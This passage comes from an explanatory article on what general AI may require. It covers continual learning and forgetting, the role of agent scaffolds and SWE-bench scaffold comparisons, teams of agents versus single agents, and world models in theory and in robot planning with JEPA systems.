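Some of the same researchers later proposed Hope, in which different parts of the network change at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the latest text, while slow parts change less often and protect older knowledge. In one experiment, they replaced some layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model with such layers and trained it further. The model then had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its context. An ordinary model lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. The version with three speeds did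 almost as well as when it learned only one language.

This directly shows that changing the weights while a model is in use can reduce forgetting, but only at a small scale. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Most of the tests measured recall from long texts, which is quite different from getting better at a job over several months. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu points out that people still choose and prepare the data such systems learn from, while a human-level learner would have to find its own.

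### Where it is a requirement and where it is a cost

Both checklists of human abilities require lasting memory, but only Burnell and colleagues would count a notes file. Bakshi requires that a system can learn new skills in any domain. Good enough notes could also meet this requirement, but a system that lost everything at the end of each session would fail in any domain where a skill takes longer than one session to learn. H.M. would fail in many of the same domains, which some readers will take as a reason to doubt Bakshi's definition.

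Under the definitions of Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Chen and colleagues, whether general intelligence requires lasting learning after training is an empirical question. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a log file would count as much as a change in the weights if it helped the system earn as much reward. Chen and colleagues' standard would require lasting learning only if too many human tasks proved impossible without it.

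If a definition accepts any kind of memory, the choice between notes and weights depends largely on cost. Suppose a company's agents read a 100,000-token handbook in each of 1,000 sessions, for a total of 100 million tokens. Training a model on the handbook ten times would process only a million tokens, at roughly three times the computation per token. Training would therefore take about 33 times less computation, if ten readings are enough to teach the material. But a provider saves a lot of money by serving many customers at once from one set of weights, and a customer with its own version loses much of that saving. Storing the handbook's keys and values for reuse also reduces the computation needed for repeated reading. For a company with few sessions or a handbook that changes every week, notes will probably remain the better choice, even if someone solves catastrophic forgetting.

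## Control programs and teams of agents

A saved note helps an agent only if something puts it back into the context window at the right moment. In most agents, the scaffold (the software around the model) does this. In 2023, when people first built agents around language models, scaffolds also broke goals into smaller ones, told the model to criticise its own work and decided when to stop. Some researchers concluded that a language model is only one component of a general intelligence, and that planning, self-checking and keeping to a goal must come from the scaffold.

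### The model as one component

Seth Herd, who had studied complex thought in the brain for over two decades, called such systems language model cognitive architectures. An early example was AutoGPT, a program that prompts a model to split the user's goal into subgoals, work on one, and judge whether the work succeeded. Psychologists call people's ability to direct their own thinking executive function. In an ordinary chat, the user supplies it by noticing a bad answer and asking again. In a later essay, *Real AGI*, Herd argues that adding reasoning, reflection, autonomy and continuous learning to a language model should be easy compared with building the model. One reader objected that people can't write the connections between these parts by hand, so a system would have to learn them.

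*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) connects the idea to older AI programs such as Soar. Soar stored a large set of if-then rules. In each cycle it found the rules that matched the situation, ranked the actions they proposed and carried out the best one. People had to write many of the rules, and the method worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. The paper's framework, CoALA, replaces most of the rules with a language model but keeps the cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and executing actions. Ordinary code runs the cycle, because the model retains nothing between calls.

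In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner lists what "pure" language models like GPT-3 lack, including lasting goals, memories of their own past and executive function. For example, a chatbot's angry reaction to an insult disappears if someone deletes the insult from the prompt. Buckner allows that the list may not fit later models. The paper suggests using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system, much as a rhyme about rabbit ears helps a child remember the steps of tying a shoe while other faculties guide the fingers.

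These arguments identify functions that a general intelligence plausibly needs, since few long jobs can be done without keeping to a goal and noticing mistakes. They give much less reason to think that separate code has to supply those functions.

### Who does what in a control loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges tax twice. The table compares a 2023-style scaffold with a minimal one.

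| Step | Elaborate scaffold | Minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The user states it; code repeats it in every prompt | The user states it; code puts it in the prompt |
| Plan | Code demands a list of subgoals; the model writes it | The model plans if and when it "decides" to |
| Act | Code picks the next subgoal; the model writes a command to search for "tax"; code runs it | The model writes the command; code runs it |
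| Observe | Code adds the search results to the prompt | Code adds the search results to the prompt |
| Check | Code asks the model whether it has met the subgoal | The model may run a test purchase |
| Repeat | Code moves to the next subgoal or tries again | Code calls the model again until it submits its work or reaches a limit |

In both designs, the model writes the plan, and code has to run the commands and keep calling the model, as with Codex. The elaborate scaffold also controls when the model plans and checks.

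### The same model in different scaffolds

A fair way to test an elaborate scaffold is to replace it with a minimal one and keep the same model. SWE-bench Verified allows this comparison on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass hidden tests. One scaffold used on it, mini-SWE-agent, has only about 100 lines of code, according to SWE-bench. The results below come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* and, for Sonnet 4, from the developers of SWE-agent, a larger scaffold.

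| Model | Scaffold | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PatchPilot | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 77.6% |

Changing the scaffold changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 20 points and Opus 4.5's by less than one point. Sonnet 4 in the minimal scaffold beat the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its best elaborate scaffold by 11 points. Some of the newer models' lead may come from memorization, because the research group Epoch AI thinks training data probably included material from this benchmark.

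Epoch AI also held that the scaffold affects scores on this benchmark as much as the model does. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this by treating each agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect of the particular pair. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 14%, though the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The estimate also depends on which models are in the sample. The full set of runs covers three years of rapid progress, so the scaffold might matter more to a developer choosing between two of this year's best models.

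*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tried three newer models in three scaffolds each. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. GLM and Kimi solved at least 96% of the tasks in nearly every case, so there was little room for a scaffold to help. But even on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32. The scaffold affected Kimi's token use more than its success rate. Kimi used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent but half as many in Pi, which has separate tools for searching and editing files.

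Other results are less favourable to the idea that strong models outgrow their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a plain loop with two designs that separate planning from action, using questions that require web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 showed a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap falls to 14 points if attempts spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures. The plain loop also had different web tools, and Starace ran all the models with their reasoning mode off. Recent models do much of their planning in that mode, so the test may exaggerate how much they need planning code.

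An unsuitable scaffold can also greatly lower a capable model's score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 54% of 50 SWE-bench problems with SWE-agent and 6% with a general-purpose scaffold. This gap shows that the interface matters, but not that it has to be elaborate.

### How training absorbs a scaffold's functions

Sumers and colleagues point out that an agent's knowledge of how to do things can be in its code or in the model's weights. Training can move a function from one to the other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that agents' odds of solving a task were roughly twice as high when they ran tests after their last edit. If half of a model's attempts end with a test, and 67% of these succeed compared with 50% of the others, the average success rate is about 58%. Attempts that end with a test beat this average, so reward training will on balance make testing more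 likely. After enough training, the model tests its work without an instruction, and the developer can delete the line of code that required it.

The developers of SWE-agent give a similar explanation for the success of their minimal scaffold. They say companies tuned the models of 2024 mainly for conversation, so scaffolds had to compensate, but trained the models of 2025 to act as coding agents. This explanation also fits the finding by Anthropic's engineers that newer Claude models no longer needed context resets or short sprints. The evidence is indirect, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

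A scaffold can still give a weaker model considerable skill. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. These raised its average score by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best one raised it from 0.489 to 0.912. The code evidently captured some of the stronger models' understanding of the tasks. The possible gain was smaller for models that were already strong.

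Training has been less successful at teaching models to check their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. The models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Compounding explains much of the drop. If each request has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The models got through 39% of chains without a failure, and completed another 12% by repairing earlier failures. But requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often, and the models rarely found the fault. When they had to judge whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

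Telling the agents only that their work had failed, and giving them one chance to repair it, raised the completion rate to 59%. The message came from tests the agents couldn't see, so the scaffold gave them information that an instruction to "check your work again" would not have. A person who couldn't see the tests would also have trouble judging whether the code worked, although a good programmer would presumably do better than chance.

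The evidence suggests that, in practice, the only control program an agent needs is one that connects the model to the world and keeps calling it. Developers may also want to set spending limits and permissions in code, where a mistake by the model can't remove them, but they would do this for safety, not because intelligence requires it.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A control program can also run many agents at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They proved that solutions to the equations describing fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison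 quotes, the agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first ones started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it.

Besides the size of the team, the strength of the underlying model could explain this success. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Even if the number of agents was decisive, it could have helped in two different ways.

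One is parallel search. If a single agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

A proof checker can then pick out the correct attempt, so the agents don't need to communicate. But this works only if one agent can complete the whole proof within its share of the budget, which averaged 13 million tokens here.

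The other is division of labour. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate results, and each attempt at one succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that must get all ten right in one go succeeds once in 10 billion attempts. If the agents check each result separately and share the ones that hold, they need about ten attempts per result, or 100 in total. To find out how much each contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same number of tokens without communication between agents.

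### Teams against single agents at equal cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of teams of agents. In 123 comparisons a team had beaten a single attempt by one model, but 53 of these leads disappeared when the model could make several independent attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, 74.7%. The debate scored higher than a single attempt only because it included five attempts. Six of the nine studies were designed to audit claims about teams, so the nine may be more negative about teams than the field as a whole.

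Agents that discuss a question can give worse answers because they adopt one another's mistakes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small Llama model, five debating copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. An agent's message can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence the agent started with. Since a team may lose information in every message, a single agent that has all the evidence and uses it perfectly would do at least as well. In the paper's tests, single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument is weaker when a model uses a long context poorly, because dividing the material among agents may then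 help.

Dividing evidence among agents doesn't by itself lead to good decisions. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-way choice among five agents, the team chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The agents on the team often failed to mention evidence that only they had.

Some controlled results favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat voting by 1.3 points with comparable compute, and that combining answers from several models beat voting by 2.7 points. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in both directions across 260 setups with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored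 80.8% higher than a single agent, which would raise a score of 35% to about 63%. On a planning game where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A coordinator that checked the agents' work also stopped many errors from spreading.

*WybeCoder* (2026) gives the clearest sign that division of labour adds something to parallel search. The system writes programs along with machine-checkable proofs that they are correct, and its agents split a proof into subgoals and share their progress. Giving one team more model calls worked better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For a single agent working sequentially, starting a second independent copy became better after about 22 calls.

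Even this doesn't make a team necessary, because one agent could in principle work through the same subgoals in turn and save each result that passed the check. This would take much longer, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent working for about 100 years.

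## World models and sensory experience

A world model is an internal predictor of how an environment changes and how actions change it. An agent working on a proof can discard a step that fails, but a robot can't undo knocking a glass off a table, so it helps if the robot can predict the fall before it moves. Critics of language models often fail to distinguish three claims, each with different evidence: that a general agent must contain a world model, that the model must be a separate part used for planning, and that the agent must learn it through the senses and not from text.

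### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs an internal model of the world to be good at a wide enough range of goals. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that an agent that keeps looking around doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

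The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

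The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot must push a door ten times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes, closing again each time. Before it starts, the robot must press a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens at most *r* times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than *r* times. A perfect agent chooses blue when *r* is 6 or less and red when *r* is 7 or more, because the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%.

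An observer who knows nothing about the door can use the switch to estimate the probability that it opens. A switch at 7 means that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. Similar bets about other states and actions reveal the rest of the environment.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

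|estimate − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, an agent with a failure rate of 10% reveals the probability to within 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 sub-goals, and to within 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a million tries, the error for the agent that handles 10,001 sub-goals could be 15 times the probability, so that agent may not have learned about the event at all.

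The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If every goal is to make something happen on the next move, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, may provide no information about the probabilities.

Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

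The theorem applies to any architecture, but "contain" has a weak meaning here. An agent contains a world model if its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment, even if it doesn't consult a model when it acts. A giant look-up table that stored a good action for every goal and situation would therefore contain one.

### When part of the world is hidden

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn if it can't see everything, as is normal outside board games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to such agents and to those that choose partly at random. Random choice weakens the result. If an agent tosses a coin to choose a button, then pushes the door as required, it succeeds half the time, but its choices reveal nothing about what it has learned. The proof therefore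 covers only agents that fail less than half the time.

The extension to hidden states is limited because its goals still refer to the true state of the world. A robot in the dark could succeed at "the door opens at most seven times" without ever learning that it had. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying state of the world.

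Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets a more useful result by requiring only that an agent do well on average when betting on future observations. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so the agent can't always identify the true one, but it must remember enough to tell apart pasts that lead to clearly different futures. If two corridors look the same and only one has an exit, the agent must remember which one it entered to bet well on what it will find. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that if nobody tells the agent its task, its memory must contain what it knows about the world.

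### LeCun's plan for a world model

LeCun wants agents to use a world model to plan. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a predictor that takes the current state and an imagined action and returns the next state. The agent sets a target and searches for a sequence of actions predicted to reach it. People can do this in situations they have never faced, whereas LeCun thinks a pure language model needs training for every situation. He accepts that generating many answers and choosing the best is a form of search, but calls it very primitive.

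The search should also happen in an abstract representation rather than in words or pixels. LeCun's example is the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule. A language model can give a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list a probability for every possible video frame. Even a 16-by-16 image whose pixels are each black or white has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible versions.

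That argument doesn't rule out predicting pixels. There are also far too many possible 256-token texts to list, but the chain rule of probability lets a model predict them one token at a time. LeCun's stronger argument is that much of a video is unpredictable detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and that training a network to predict it wastes effort.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that they trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The software cuts each clip into small patches and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the lists for the hidden patches. Another copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the correct lists:

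Loss = |predicted representation − representation of the hidden patch|

The networks could make the prediction perfect but useless by giving every patch the same representation, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, training never adjusts the second encoder directly. Instead, its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights.

The system still can't predict the effects of its actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and the arm's recorded movements. The predictor uses the current representation and a movement to predict the next representation.

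To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal and samples 800 possible actions. It keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the goal, samples again near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one movement, and the process starts again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using Cosmos, a model that generates video, even though Cosmos used a tenth as many samples.

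### How well the robots do

In two laboratories that were not in its training data, V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that goes straight from images to actions without planning, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But people gave V-JEPA 2 two pictures of intermediate stages as well as one of the final goal, and tried several camera positions to find one that worked.

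Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate pictures and trained much larger predictors on data from 12 kinds of robot. They also tested two vision-language-action models, which usually start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output robot movements. These are the success rates on a real arm:

| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
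|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Typed instruction | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Typed instruction | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The systems had different training and different kinds of goals, so Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Still, the planners did better on the simpler tasks and worse on the longest one, where planning ought to help most. RoboJEPA's 27% is also far below V-JEPA 2's results on pick-and-place tasks. The setups differ, but the intermediate pictures probably spared V-JEPA 2 much of the planning.

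Long plans are hard for a JEPA because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so LeCun's objection that errors compound also applies to his own design. When Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA on two-step predictions, larger models often did no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle in simulation. Training on ten-step predictions largely fixed this.

A newer method, from *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), scores each possible plan in a single forward pass by how likely it is given the goal, instead of predicting step by step. A robot arm using this method completed 85 of 100 trials when given a picture of the goal, and 94 when given typed instructions. When it instead scored plans by the usual distance between predicted and desired representations, it completed 60 from a picture.

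These results are good evidence that planning with a learned world model works for short tabletop tasks with a robot arm. Those tasks are much simpler than clearing a dinner table, LeCun's own example of what robots can't do.

### Does the model have to be a separate part?

Even researchers who use JEPAs don't always separate prediction from action. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model both to predict the next state and to propose actions. The model can act directly or use its predictions to choose between its proposals. Its success rate on tasks that involve contact with objects was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and it planned about 32 times as fast.

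*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that building prediction into the controller avoids a fragile handoff between a world model and a separate program that acts. But this design makes it harder to tell whether the controller has learned how the world works or the extra training merely improved its representations.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a mathematical reason why one network can do both jobs:

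P(action, outcome | history) = P(action | history) × P(outcome | history, action)

The first factor on the right is a policy, which chooses actions, and the second is a world model. A network that learns the joint distribution has learned both. Ordinary text gives a language model practice at both. The model has to predict an outcome from an action to continue "She let go of the cup, and it", and infer an action from an outcome to continue "The cup fell because she".

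LeCun would reply that knowing these probabilities isn't the same as searching with them, but a model that writes out its reasoning can search, even if slowly, by considering a move, predicting what follows and trying another. LeCun said in April 2026 that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 five months later are hard to reconcile with that claim, because it is difficult to see how a system could finish unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people without predicting what its moves would do.

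### What a child sees

LeCun also claims that systems must "learn world models from sensory input", in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* His main argument, as The Decoder reports it, compares the amounts of data that language models and children learn from. A large language model may train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data, some 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes alone. (The Decoder also gives a rate of 20 megabytes per second, which would make the child's total about ten times larger.) The child understands that objects fall and still exist when hidden, while language models struggle with basic physical tasks.

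Counting bytes exaggerates the difference because vision is much more repetitive than text, with each moment nearly identical to the next. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still grow up generally intelligent, which the argument implies they could not. But they have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so their case doesn't show that a mind could do without any senses.

Acting may matter more than watching for learning how the world works. LeCun describes babies of about eight months who repeatedly throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot movement, which suggests that a system may need only a little experience of acting. But people had operated the robot by remote control, so the system never had to decide which actions were worth trying.

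Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who debated LeCun, replied that language models solve new Olympiad problems and develop internal circuits for mathematics that nobody programmed. This is a good answer to the charge that they only repeat text, but it doesn't address physical understanding.

### An Othello board and a map of New York

Better evidence comes from models that seem to represent a world despite being trained only on symbols. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 2022 experiment on Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid. Researchers trained a small GPT-type model on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play.

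Researchers usually find such representations by training a probe, a small extra network, to read information such as the contents of a square from the model's activity. They can then alter the activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues point out that the probe learns from labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the model or the probe. A model can also represent the current board without predicting how a move will change it.

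Good predictions don't guarantee a good internal map, either. Transformer describes a later study in which transformer models learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A model can get the usual next turn right with a bad map, much as an agent with only immediate goals can do well without knowing any probabilities. The theorem implies that a driver with such a map would fail at some longer goals, perhaps when a closed road forced a detour. So training on text or symbols can produce a world model, but a low prediction error doesn't show that it has done so.

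JEPAs predict representations, but *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that this does not by itself ensure that a model recovers physical quantities or ignores irrelevant texture.

### Words and the things they refer to

Philosophers use the term "grounding" for the connection between a word and what it refers to. Some argue that a system trained only on text can connect words only to other words, so it can't understand any of them. The robot model π₀.₅ may illustrate a practical version of the problem. It never succeeded at lifting an object, and Zholus and colleagues suspect the reason is that its robot training data rarely contained verbs like "lift". The word must be common in the text used to train such models, but that apparently wasn't enough for π₀.₅ to learn the action.

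But the same model succeeded at more than half of the pick-and-place trials, for which robot data was plentiful. This suggests that a system can learn words from text and attach them to movements later, although it needs examples. Language can also be added after a system has learned from video. Assran and colleagues joined their video encoder, trained without any language, to a language model, and the pair gave the best results among models of its size on several video question-answering tests.

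Many leading language models now take images as well as text, so the dispute is less and less about text-only systems. Whether a general intelligence must have its own senses depends partly on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist includes sight and hearing, for example, while Chen and colleagues don't require a body. A separate question is whether a system could learn about the physical world without relying on anyone's senses. Language models can't be used to test this, because people with senses produced their training text.
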